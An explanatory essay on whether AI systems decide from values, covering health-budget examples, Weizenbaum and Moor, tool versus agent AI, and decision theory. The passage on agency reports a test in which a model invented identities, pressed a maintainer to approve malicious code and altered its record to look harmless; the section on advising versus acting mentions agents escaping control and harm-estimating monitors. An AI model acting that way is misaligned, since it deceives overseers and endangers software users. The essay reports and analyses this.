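# Can AI systems make decisions based on values?

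## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now provide advice on what to do as well as factual information, and some also carry out the action. The question is whether such a system can make a decision based on values, or can only work out what follows from values that people have given it. Engineers, philosophers and the companies that build the systems disagree. Public bodies and firms face the question whenever they decide how much to leave to a machine.

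Suppose a regional health authority can fund one of three new programmes: screening adults in the towns for high blood pressure, sending mobile clinics to remote villages without doctors, or setting up a fund to pay hospital bills that would otherwise ruin families. The officials give an AI system the costs, population figures and medical evidence, and ask which programme is best. The system recommends the mobile clinics and gives a page of reasons.

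The officials could agree on every figure in the file and still disagree about that reply. *Aligning values and outcomes in priority-setting for health* (Seidman and Atun, 2016) sorts the values behind health budgets into three groups. Utilitarians want the greatest total benefit. Liberals start from the rights of individuals, and the egalitarians among them want everyone to have a minimum of care. Communitarians judge a policy by whether it fits the community's values and the kind of society it is trying to be. A utilitarian minister would probably choose the screening if it buys the most health for the money. An egalitarian would lean towards the villages even at a higher cost per patient, and a communitarian in a country that values mutual support might well choose the fund. Seidman and Atun hold that there is "no formula" for choosing among health priorities.

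People on both sides of the dispute use some ordinary words loosely, so this section defines them. An option is an action the decision-maker can take, in this case funding the screening, the clinics or the bill fund. An outcome is a state of the world that may result from an option. One option can have several possible outcomes, since the villagers may flock to the clinics or distrust them and stay at home.

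An objective is the standard used to score a system's results, whether someone stated it or the system acquired it in training. One example is "as many years of healthy life as possible for the budget." A value is something that a person or system treats as worth promoting or respecting, such as health, or fairness between towns and villages. The example objective captures the value of health fairly well but omits fairness. A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that shows in answers or conduct. It doesn't reveal the reason for the ranking.

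### Four questions in one

"Can the system decide which programme is best?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four, and a person can consistently answer yes to some of them and no to others:

- Can the system select an option?
- Does its selection rest on values?
- Are those values its own?
- Should anyone give it the decision?

The system plainly can select in a thin sense, since it was given three programmes and named one. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) likewise says that language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, "do make decisions if we prompt them to do so". It adds that getting a particular choice right is not what distinguishes human decision-making, which also involves keeping one's choices in line with one's goals. Some people would not say that a system "decides" unless it does this too.

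It is harder to tell from outside whether the selection rests on values. The reply may have favoured the clinics because the model gives some weight to fairness, or because the clinics came first in the list. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, found both kinds of influence in one model. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 over 30,000 pairs of invented patients and told it that the two patients in each pair had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. It had to choose one of them to receive a scarce service. With everything else equal and the order of listing balanced out, an even-handed model would pick each patient half the time. They estimated that this model would pick an Indigenous patient over a White one about 81 per cent of the time, and a high-status professional over an hourly worker only about 31 per cent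 of the time. This looks like a value, though a contestable one, of favouring people whom society has treated worse. But the model also picked the patient listed first in 77 per cent of all pairs, which does not reflect a value anyone holds. Because the test forced a choice between equals and gave the model no way to choose at random, it shows how this model breaks ties, but not that social status would outweigh a real difference in medical need.

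The page of reasons is not much help either, because a model can justify the same advice with different values on request. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, uses a prompt that asks for four replies to each everyday dilemma, one for each pairing of two recommendations with two values. A paragraph about fairness in the health authority's reply is therefore weak evidence that fairness produced the recommendation.

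Even if fairness did produce the decision, it could be the fairness of the authority, whose officials wrote it into their request, or of the developers who trained the system. A civil servant can faithfully apply her ministry's policy on rural care for years without believing in it, and people who say that an AI system applies values but has none are making a similar distinction. People disagree about what "having" a value means, and the word has more than one sense.

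Whether to hand over the decision is another separate question. A hospital may let a stock-control program reorder bandages even though the program has no values in any sense. A health economist may have excellent values and sound judgement but no authority to spend public money. Seidman and Atun recommend a procedure called "accountability for reasonableness", which makes the legitimacy of a health decision depend on how the authority reached it. The authority must publish the decision and its rationale, give reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant, and provide a way to challenge and revise the result. Public regulation must ensure that all this happens. A recommendation to fund the clinics could be correct and still fail all of these conditions.

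The question is also about reliability. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) had six language models act as assistants and choose between a user's money and comfort. It found too many irregularities to trust the models fully with such choices. The models dated from early 2025 or before and have since been replaced by newer ones, but the same kind of test still applies.

### Where an evaluation enters three kinds of system

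So far, "the AI system" could be almost anything. How the system works affects where the evaluation comes from and whether anyone can find it.

The simplest kind of system is a program with written rules. An official might write one rule that removes any programme over budget and a second that selects, from those left, the one that reaches the most people who have no doctor. The system checks each option against these rules and returns the clinics. The official made the evaluation in advance by writing the second rule, and anyone who can read that rule can object to it. The rule can fail in cases the official did not foresee. For example, it would still select a programme that reached the most people without a doctor if the treatment did them no good.

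An optimiser instead uses a scoring function, a formula from its designers that gives each option a number, and searches for the option with the highest score. This search is trivial with three programmes, but when there are thousands of ways to split a budget, it may find a plan that no official would have thought of. How the options are evaluated depends on what the formula counts and how heavily it weighs each factor.

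Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, provide a real formula of this sort, for deciding which neighbourhoods should get more testing of children for lead poisoning:

score = α × P + β × U + γ × H

Here P is the rate of high lead levels among children already tested, U the percentage of children not yet tested, and H the share of residents on public health insurance. The researchers fixed α, the weight on P, at 0.5 because they judged the measured rate to be the primary sign of risk. They derived the other two weights from how closely insurance tracks lead levels in the data. A correlation can inform a weight, but it can't establish that measured harm should count for half, so somebody had to judge that. A formula also gives no weight to what it omits. *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation* points out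 that when money is short, a policy that maximises a population's total healthy life years, the usual measure in health planning, can damage the health of some groups within it.

A language model is a neural network, with no such rule or formula to inspect. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set a language model's parameters in two stages.

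In pre-training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. At each point it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the words "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8 per cent to "participants" and 6 per cent to "women". The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text, but it does not yet reliably answer questions. Given a request to choose a health programme, it continues the text, perhaps with further questions, as in an exam paper. The network already contains evaluations in a sense, because people argue about fairness, money and medicine all over the web, and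 it has absorbed the patterns of both good and bad arguments.

Post-training turns the language model into an assistant. Developers first train it further to predict text, using requests paired with good replies. InstructGPT, an early model of this type, learned from roughly 13,000 such examples written by people. Next, people rank several replies to the same request. A separate network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give any reply a score that estimates how much people would like it. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. Some developers also use a document of written principles. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude criticises and revises its draft replies against such a document during training.

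People make evaluations when they write sample replies, rank replies or draft principles. The official who types the request also makes one if she mentions fairness. Training blends most of these evaluations into the model's parameters, where nobody can look up how much weight a village patient gets relative to a town patient.

Many language models can also act through tools. The model writes commands, and the software around it carries them out and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. This lets the model search for the current cost of a clinic, run a calculation or, if it has access to the accounts, send the payment. A system that pursues an objective through a series of its own actions is called an agent.

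Afane and colleagues compared their formula with language models that could search the web. They asked five configurations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to distribute 1,000 test kits in each of three American cities. The request listed four considerations but gave no weights. The models' top three areas matched the researchers' top three between 22 and 66 per cent of the time, depending on the configuration. Some of the disagreement was factual, because the models relied on outdated figures and on articles with no data behind them. The models may also have weighted the four considerations differently, and the accuracy score cannot separate these two causes. But weighting alone would hardly explain the results in Washington, where one district had nearly double the lead rate of any other and two configurations left it out of their top three.

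### The two answers

People who think that AI supplies calculation while humans supply purpose can still accept that AI is very capable. Palfrey, in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, grants that AI systems now produce new knowledge, and mentions an OpenAI model that solved in less than a week a mathematical problem that had defeated experts for decades. But he argues that AI cannot settle which outcomes are worth pursuing. Questions about justice or liberty have no single solution, so skill at finding solutions is not enough to answer them. Green (2026), in *AI is our most powerful tool*, compares AI to the pocket calculator, which replaced the engineer's slide rule but never decided which bridge to build.

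Both rest on an argument made in The Philippine Star's *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* (2026), that optimising requires a target and the machine does not select that target. A defender can argue that this holds for all three kinds of system, because in each one a person supplies the evaluation by writing a rule, fixing a weight or ranking replies. On this view, the recommendation to fund the clinics is a human judgement, even though it has passed through many steps in a machine.

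The views of the column's two philosophers have different implications for this argument. David Hume held that desire sets our ends and reason only finds ways to reach them. If he was right, human reasoning does not choose its ends either, and the contrast with machines has to rest on people having desires that machines lack. Immanuel Kant held that reason can also examine whether an end is worth having, so a defender of the argument who follows him must show that no machine can do that.

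Those who think that AI systems already make evaluative decisions start from situations that the systems' instructions don't cover. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) compare guiding a model by clear rules with relying on its judgement. Rules are predictable and easy to check, but they fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Judgement adapts to such situations but is less predictable. They generally favour judgement, and want the model to identify the best action where rules give no guidance. A writer for Lawfare counted only seven absolute prohibitions in the document, and at least fourteen competing values that the model must weigh in no set order.

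The health authority did not specify in its request how much weight to give total health against fairness to the villages. No developer had specified this either, because none had heard of the case. But a recommendation based on comparing the two must give each some weight, and on this view the system did the weighing, because no person did. Defenders of this view say it is no objection that the system's standards came from training, since people get theirs from upbringing. Askell and colleagues go further and tell the model that it may regard the values it acquired in training as its own.

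The document is evidence of what the developer is aiming for. The developer concedes that the model's behaviour may fall short of those aims, and a company's description of its product cannot establish what goes on inside it. The argument that these decisions are calculation also has a gap. Tracing every standard back to a person does not show who weighed those standards against each other in a case that no person had considered.

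The two sides are closer on whether to hand the decision to AI, at least for now. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, says in IBM's *The ethicist’s rule* that only the human being is accountable for what a system produces. Askell and colleagues also want the model to let people stop and correct it, but their reason is that people cannot yet verify whether its values and abilities are good enough to trust. Better ways of checking would weaken that reason but not Rossi's.

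## Whether a computer decides or only calculates

The dispute about who does the weighing predates language models. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers could perform them. The philosopher James Moor replied in 1979 that computers do make decisions, and that people should use evidence to determine which ones they make well, though he too named something he would never hand over to a computer.

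### Deciding and choosing

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that worked by simple pattern matching. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's words into questions, yet people confided in it. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry (2023) quotes Weizenbaum, who was alarmed at how quickly and deeply they became emotionally involved.

People often state Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing in words that are not his. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of Weizenbaum's book of the same name, describes deciding as a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, and choice as the product of judgement. On this account, judgement can include emotions and can compare apples with oranges without first turning both into numbers. In the sentence Berry quotes from the book, Weizenbaum writes only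 that instrumental reason, which works out how to reach a given end, can make decisions, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". So he did not deny that computers decide, only that deciding amounts to choosing.

It is not clear what choosing adds to calculating. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum, who refuses to call a decision reached by logic alone a "judgment" because it is a calculation with only one possible outcome. The number of possible outcomes is a poor test by itself, because a judge who would always reach the same verdict on the same evidence may still be judging, and a program that draws lots can reach many outcomes without judging anything.

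Weizenbaum (1976) clarifies his position in *A Response to John McCarthy*, his reply to a hostile review by McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. He points out that his book sets no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argues that a computer's intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs, because it acquires its knowledge through a different experience of the world from a person's.

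From this he concludes that the limits on using computers are ethical. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he says that computers can produce judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also argues that because nobody now knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. Building a wise computer would remove this second objection but not the first, which applies to any computer.

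Psychotherapy was Weizenbaum's main example. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient lost in the process. He argued that a surgeon needs some psychological distance while cutting but should still see the patient as a whole person, and that the patient should never have to regard himself as a mere object. He feared that therapy by computer would necessarily make patients see themselves that way. A better cure rate would not answer this objection. But the objection is partly a prediction about patients, and in the reply he supports it with analogies and no evidence.

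Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduces the book to an argument that is easier to examine:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore experience that no language can describe.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

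Both premises are open to challenge. Buchanan notes that treating people as anonymous entities is sometimes desirable, as in voting. The second premise also depends heavily on the word "fully". No judge fully understands the people in her court, so a defender of the premise has to explain why partial understanding disqualifies a computer but not a judge.

The review also says that Weizenbaum would rule out projects that attack life itself, or that put a computer in place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", whatever their benefits. He also wanted researchers to renounce projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. He offered these as his own criteria and asked others only to have the courage to refuse what their inner voice tells them is wrong. Buchanan replies that unforeseeable side effects would count against almost any interesting research on energy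 or transport, and that people do not necessarily feel safer knowing that a stranger has consulted his conscience. He proposes a program that can show its line of reasoning, used by a manager who understands it and is willing to overrule it.

### Moor's case for evidence

*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make* (Moor, 1979) distinguishes two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating and evaluating the possible actions and basing the selection on that evaluation. A sceptic can accept that computers, like a tossed coin, decide in the narrow sense but deny that they ever do so in the broad sense.

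Moor's counterexample is Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers (draughts). It could not search the whole game, which Samuel put at about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. So it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a polynomial, in its simplest form:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature of the board, such as a particular arrangement of pieces, and each w is that feature's weight. A person could calculate the same polynomial, but more slowly. The program played many games, sometimes against itself, and changed the weights and tried new features as it went. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a champion. On each turn it found the available moves, evaluated them and selected one based on the evaluation, which is all that deciding in the broad sense requires.

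Moor considers two objections to the claim that computers make decisions. The first is that deciding must be conscious. But people often choose food or clothes without knowing why, and make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. The second is that people make the decisions and only use computers to do so. Moor thinks this confuses the power to decide, which comes from authority and position, with the ability to decide. A president, for example, still makes decisions even though voters use the president to make them.

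This refutes the view that computers only calculate, if "only" means they do not evaluate, but it does not refute Weizenbaum, who had already accepted that instrumental reason makes decisions. The checkers program had one goal, winning, which it did not choose.

Moor then asks how anyone could know that a computer decides well, and proposes two kinds of evidence: the record of past decisions and the justifications offered for them. Where standards are clear, the record is usually enough. If a bettor keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. Where standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, people cannot easily sort the decisions into correct and incorrect, so the justifications matter more.

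His example for fuzzy standards is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules, each giving a conclusion or action for a stated set of conditions. It could show a doctor how it had reached its advice and why it needed a certain fact. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

MYCIN's explanations deserved some trust because they came from the rules that produced its advice. A language model can supply reasons for either side, so its reasons don't offer the same assurance. Moor's method depends more on justifications when the standard is fuzzier, but for today's systems justifications are the weaker of his two kinds of evidence.

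Moor replies to Weizenbaum that being an outsider to human life means lacking information, and that an informed outsider can be competent. A doctor from abroad may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer may be good at treating infections even though it never catches one. Moor also argues that Weizenbaum has not shown that the "bases" of a computer's decisions must always be unacceptable, whether the word means its internal workings or the reasons it gives. A computer might one day support its verdicts with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

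This is a good reply to a claim about competence, but a weaker one to the worry about psychotherapy. That worry was that patients would be harmed by knowing a machine was treating them, however well it did so.

Moor goes on to reject three general rules about what to keep from computers:

- *Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.* A computer that made far better medical decisions would save lives, and this could outweigh the pleasure of deciding.
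- *Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that it may be worth losing some competence to spare people from it.
- *Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.* If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, there would be a strong case for not letting them take over.

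He does keep one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. We judge every other decision by those goals, so if a computer changed them, we would have no further standard for judging the change. His example is a computer that promotes computer welfare at the expense of human welfare.

Moor thinks this prohibition gives up little, because people rarely decide to change their basic values. That may be true of the values, but it is doubtful for "the priorities among them". The health authority's officials all valued both total health and fairness, and their only difficulty was deciding how much of one to give up for the other. If settling that counts as setting a priority among basic values, Moor's rule forbids the AI system from choosing between the clinics and the screening, and from making many other public decisions.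 If it doesn't count, a computer could settle such trade-offs one at a time and, over many cases, establish a priority that no one had approved. Moor does not say how general a priority has to be before his rule applies to it.

### Four systems and what they leave open

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. It selects in Moor's narrow sense, but it doesn't investigate or compare anything. Whoever set the dial chose the goal and the manufacturer chose the means, so nothing is left to settle.

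Only the rules and the definition of winning are fixed for a chess engine. Strong engines find moves their programmers could never have found, so it would be odd to say the programmers decided on those moves. Still, the scores an engine gives to positions are in effect estimates of how likely it is to win. If it overrates bishops, it has made a factual mistake about chess, which will show when it loses games.

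A route planner that trades time against tolls has a different problem. Suppose it ranks roads by this sum, lowest first:

cost = toll + v × travel time

Here v is the value of an hour. One road is free and takes 50 minutes, and the other has a €6 toll and takes 35. If v is €20, the total is €16.67 for the free road and €17.67 for the toll road, so the planner ranks the free road first. If v is €30, the totals are €25.00 and €23.50, so it ranks the toll road first. The order changes when v is €24.

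Facts about the roads don't determine which v is right. If the driver enters the figure, she makes the evaluation and the planner does the arithmetic. If the company ships a default, it makes the evaluation for her. The planner could also estimate v from her past trips. That is a factual estimate of her preferences, but using it assumes that last month's habits still apply today, when she may be driving to a hospital.

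Now suppose the health authority has funded its mobile clinics, and gives an AI agent £50,000 and the instruction to get more villagers to use them. The agent could pay for buses, radio advertisements or telephone calls. The cheapest way to raise attendance is probably to remind people who live near the stops and might well have come anyway. Reaching the housebound would cost far more per visit. The instruction doesn't specify whether ten easy visits are worth more than three difficult ones, or how often the agent may contact people who haven't replied. The agent will settle both questions in practice by carrying out any plan, whether or not it represented them as questions.

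These cases differ in discretion, or how much the instructions leave open. A system can have discretion over means (how to reach the goal) and over evaluation (what counts as a better result). The thermostat has neither. The chess engine has enormous discretion over means but almost none over evaluation. If nobody has set v, the route planner has a little discretion over evaluation, limited to choosing that number. The agent has a lot of both.

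The word "tool" is a poor way to classify the four systems. In the ordinary sense, all four are tools because people use them for their own purposes. If a tool is instead something that does not act by itself, the route planner is a tool but the thermostat is not, since it turns on the heating without anyone's approval.

How much discretion a machine has also depends as much on its assignment as on the machine itself. The same agent would have almost none if the authority told it to post one leaflet to every address on a list. Moor gives an example of a computer being credited with discretion it didn't have. A company announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, but the computer only worked out which 20 per cent of the staff had the least seniority. The managers had decided how many people to dismiss and by what criterion.

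A system with wide discretion may still use it arbitrarily, as GPT-5 did when it favoured whichever patient came first in the list. Discretion over evaluation is therefore not evidence of judgement, although choosing in Weizenbaum's sense requires it. In these terms, Moor's prohibition is that people should never give a computer discretion over the most basic evaluations.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

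In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting AI by letting it advise but not act. He made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* uses Google Maps as the model for such an AI. He writes that Google Maps plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

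A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data, and then displays the result along with the alternatives and their likely consequences. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. A person using a tool therefore has a chance to notice that a plan is terrible before it is carried out.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in 2016 that AI agents would outperform tool AIs. His economic argument is that a system that waits for a person's approval is slower and more expensive, so those who let their systems act will tend to beat those who don't. He also argued that a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem should learn more than one that only receives the data it is given. One counter-argument is that a company can train its system on pooled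 data from millions of users, so the system need not learn by acting. But the economic argument has held up well. Developers now routinely give language models software tools, and turning an adviser into an agent takes little extra programming.

Branwen's argument is about what people will build, not whether they should build it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and several colleagues argued in 2025 that highly capable agents could escape human control, and proposed a non-agentic alternative called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals in the world. It could also guard other systems by estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, so that the action can be blocked if the probability is too high. The predictor itself might have no goals, but the arrangement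 as a whole would still depend on value judgments, because somebody must define harm and decide how high a probability is too high.

Karnofsky's tool needs an evaluation even earlier, in its first step, because the parameter it maximises is an evaluation, just as v is in the route planner. Someone or something has already put a value on the driver's time before she sees a ranked list. An adviser that ranks options and an agent that carries out the top one may apply the same standard and differ only in who takes the last step. The health authority's system only gave advice but had considerable discretion, whereas a script that checks a server every minute and emails an engineer when the server fails has no discretion, even though it acts all day without approval.

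An adviser can avoid some of this by not ranking the options. The planner could report only "50 minutes, free" and "35 minutes, €6". Without knowing v, it could also drop any road that is both slower and more expensive than another, provided the driver cares only about time and money and not, for example, the view. The authority could ask for a similar table of its three programmes. This works for a handful of options, but with thousands of ways to split a budget, the list would usually still be too long to read after the system had removed the clearly inferior plans. Shortening it further requires some view of what matters more. Someone also has to choose the columns, and a table of costs and years of healthy life omits fairness just as a formula based on them would.

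Keeping a person in the last step is still useful because she can refuse. But she can correct the system's evaluation only if she can see that it made one.

### What kind of agent

Philosophers often set stricter conditions for agency than engineers do, but they disagree about what those conditions are. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) surveys their views. On the standard view, an agent must have mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its intentional actions. The philosopher Christian List requires states that represent how things are, states that encode how the agent would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. He thinks firms, courts and states qualify. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, require a system to mark itself off from its surroundings and to have norms that arise from its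 own conditions of existence. Two researchers applied the enactivist conditions to current language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

Fourie instead asks what type of agency a system would have. He classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its locus, or bearer (human or non-human). Moral agency depends on inner motivation and intention. Legal agency is the ability of a legal person to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. He calls three of the eight possible combinations conventional, three contested and two controversial. An adult who signs a contract is a conventional case (individual, legal, human), and so is a corporation that signs one (collective, legal, non-human). Whether a corporation can be a moral agent is contested.

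A single AI system is individual and non-human, which puts it in the two controversial combinations. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the high threshold for moral agency. He leaves legal agency open, because the law already grants it to things without minds. If the authority's AI agent hires buses for the clinics today, the authority, a conventional legal agent, would ordinarily be the party to the contract, so nobody needs to settle the software's status.

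Fourie doubts that this will always be enough. His main example is a cyber-security test reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented several identities and tried to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie suggests that when no one can trace such conduct to a particular human decision, giving the system legal agency might one day add accountability, without replacing the responsibility of developers and owners. The incident shows a system using discretion about how to pursue its goal, in a way its testers had not asked for. It is weaker support for a new legal status, because people set up the test and gave the model its goal, and the law often holds people liable for conduct they did not order.

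The typology sorts agents by kind rather than by how much agency they have. The thermostat, if it counted as an agent at all, would be in the same individual, non-human category as the system with £50,000 to spend. Fourie leaves differences of degree to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "agentic profiles", which rate a system's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Discretion, meaning how much a particular assignment leaves for the system to decide, is a further difference of degree.

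Separating legal from moral agency also means that a legislature could let an AI system sign contracts without settling Weizenbaum's question of whether it chooses or only decides. Corporations already sign contracts, and no one has to show that they are wise.

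## The inputs needed to choose a best outcome

Economists and decision theorists have worked out what a system has to fill in when its instructions leave it discretion. The economist Hayek (1945) gave a short version of the list in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that if planners have all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the problem that remains is "purely one of logic". A person or machine needs all three to calculate a best outcome, and he thought that no planner for a whole society ever has them all.

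Suppose the health authority has money for one more programme and can choose among three that cost the same:

- A, an established treatment, saves 100 people for certain.
- B, a new vaccine, saves 240 people if it works and nobody if it fails. The probability that it works is 0.5.
- C, a set of clinics in the poorest district, saves 80 people, all from the worst-off group in the region.

Programmes A and B reach nobody in the worst-off group. To identify the best programme, a system needs seven inputs: options, possible states of the world, probabilities, a model of what each option leads to, an evaluation of outcomes, a decision rule, and limits on what anyone may do.

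### What fails when an input is missing

A system can only rank the options it has. If no official thought of splitting the money between A and C, even a perfect ranking of the three programmes will leave out a plan that some officials might prefer. The system could generate options of its own, but there are endlessly many, so it needs some way to judge which ones are worth considering.

A state of the world is a circumstance that affects the outcome but that the decision-maker can't control. The example has two states, one in which the vaccine works and one in which it fails. If the vaccine must stay cold and nobody listed a long power cut as a possible state, B will look better than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes research on this problem, which specialists call unawareness. Only people who suspect that they have missed something can allow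 for it, for example by looking at how often they have been surprised in the past.

Without probabilities, the officials know only that B could be the best programme or the worst. Often they will have a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If experts put the vaccine's chance of working between 0.4 and 0.6, B saves between 96 and 144 people on average, compared with A's 100. The choice then depends on how cautious the officials are, which evidence about the vaccine doesn't settle. A cautious official might judge each programme by its lowest average and choose A. One who weighs both the lowest and highest averages will choose B unless she gives the lowest more than about 92 per cent of the weight.

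A model of consequences connects each option and state to an outcome. Without it, a system could know exactly how likely the vaccine is to work and still not know how many people it would save. The model also has to include any effect the choice has on the circumstances. For example, a smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat the length of her life as a fixed state, because smoking shortens it.

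A system needs an evaluation that rates some outcomes as better than others. Without one, it can print a complete table of who lives and who dies under each programme, but it has no basis for recommending one. A ranking of outcomes isn't enough either, because the size of the gaps between them also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She would most like to be dry without it, next dry with it, and least of all wet. If she gives these outcomes 10, 5 and 0 points, taking the umbrella has the higher average, 5 against 4. If she gives them 8, 4 and 2, which keeps the same order, leaving it at home has the higher average, 4.4 against 4.

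A decision rule uses probabilities and evaluations to select an option. An official who cares only about the number of lives saved picks B if her rule is to take the highest average, but A if her rule is to take the option with the best worst-case result, which economists call maximin. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, explains that the philosopher John Rawls used maximin to argue for special concern for the worst-off. Rawls imagined people choosing how to arrange a society without knowing their place in it, and thought they would judge each arrangement by its worst place. Quiggin considers maximin an extreme way of weighting outcomes.

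Limits such as budgets, laws and the need for consent rule out an option however well it scores. A system that lacked these limits might recommend testing the vaccine on villagers without telling them, because a quick answer would save lives.

Research can in principle supply the states, the probabilities and the model, but it can't supply the evaluation, the rule or the moral limits in the same way. The model also depends on value judgments, because someone has to decide which features of an outcome to record. For example, a model that reports only the number of people saved leaves out the fact that C helps the worst-off.

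### Three evaluations of the same facts

The standard decision rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. For an option *a*, this is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

P(s) is the probability of the state *s*. U is a utility function, which gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Σₛ means adding up probability times utility over all possible states. The formula assumes that the option chosen doesn't change the probabilities. Where it does, as for the smoker, one uses the probability of each outcome given the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to given ends.

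If utility is simply the number of lives saved, the expected utility of B is 0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 0 = 120. The table compares this with two other utility functions:

| Utility function | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives saved | 100 | 120 | 80 | B |
| Square root of lives saved | 10 | 7.7 | 8.9 | A |
| Lives saved, each worst-off life counting as 1.6 | 100 | 120 | 128 | C |

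All three rows use the same options, probabilities, model and decision rule, but each has a different "best" programme. In the bottom row, C is best if a worst-off life is given any weight above 1.5, and no medical evidence could show whether the right weight is 1.4 or 1.6.

The square root makes each further life count for less. Going from nobody to 100 people adds 10 points, while going from 100 to 240 adds only about 5.5. Few officials believe that the hundredth person matters less than the first. Those who prefer A probably don't want to gamble with lives, but the standard theory doesn't separate a dislike of risk from a view about how much each extra life is worth. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative separates them by adding a function for a person's attitude to risk. For example, an official might let a 0.5 chance of a gain count for only 0.25. B then scores 0.25 × 240 = 60, and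 A comes out ahead even though every life counts the same.

Facts can also change the answer. If the vaccine's chance of working is 0.4 instead of 0.5, B saves 96 people on average, and an official who counts lives should switch to A. But how much a fact matters depends on the evaluation. Counting lives favours B whenever its chance is above about 0.42. With the extra weight for the worst-off, B needs a chance above 0.53 to beat C, and with square roots it needs about 0.65 to beat A. An official who uses either of these last two evaluations would therefore make the same choice whether the chance is 0.4 or 0.5.

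### The value of finding out

Suppose a trial could establish whether the vaccine works before the authority spends the money. An official who counts lives saved would fund B after a success and A after a failure. She would save an average of 0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 100 = 170 lives, compared with 120 if she funds B without a trial. The information is therefore worth 50 lives on average, and the trial is worth running if its delay and expense would lead to fewer than 50 additional deaths.

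A less reliable trial is worth less. Suppose it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the vaccine works. After a good result, the chance that the vaccine works rises to 0.8, so she funds B and saves 192 people on average. After a bad result, the chance falls to 0.2, so she funds A and saves 100. The two results are equally likely, so with the trial she saves 146 people on average, 26 more than without it.

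The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may be relevant to her decision, provided she updates her probabilities in the standard way. But evidence has value only if it could change what she does. Someone who counts a worst-off life as more than three ordinary ones would give C over 240 points, which beats B even if the vaccine works, so the trial has no value to her. Advice to collect more data first may sound neutral, but it also depends on how one values the outcomes.

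### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

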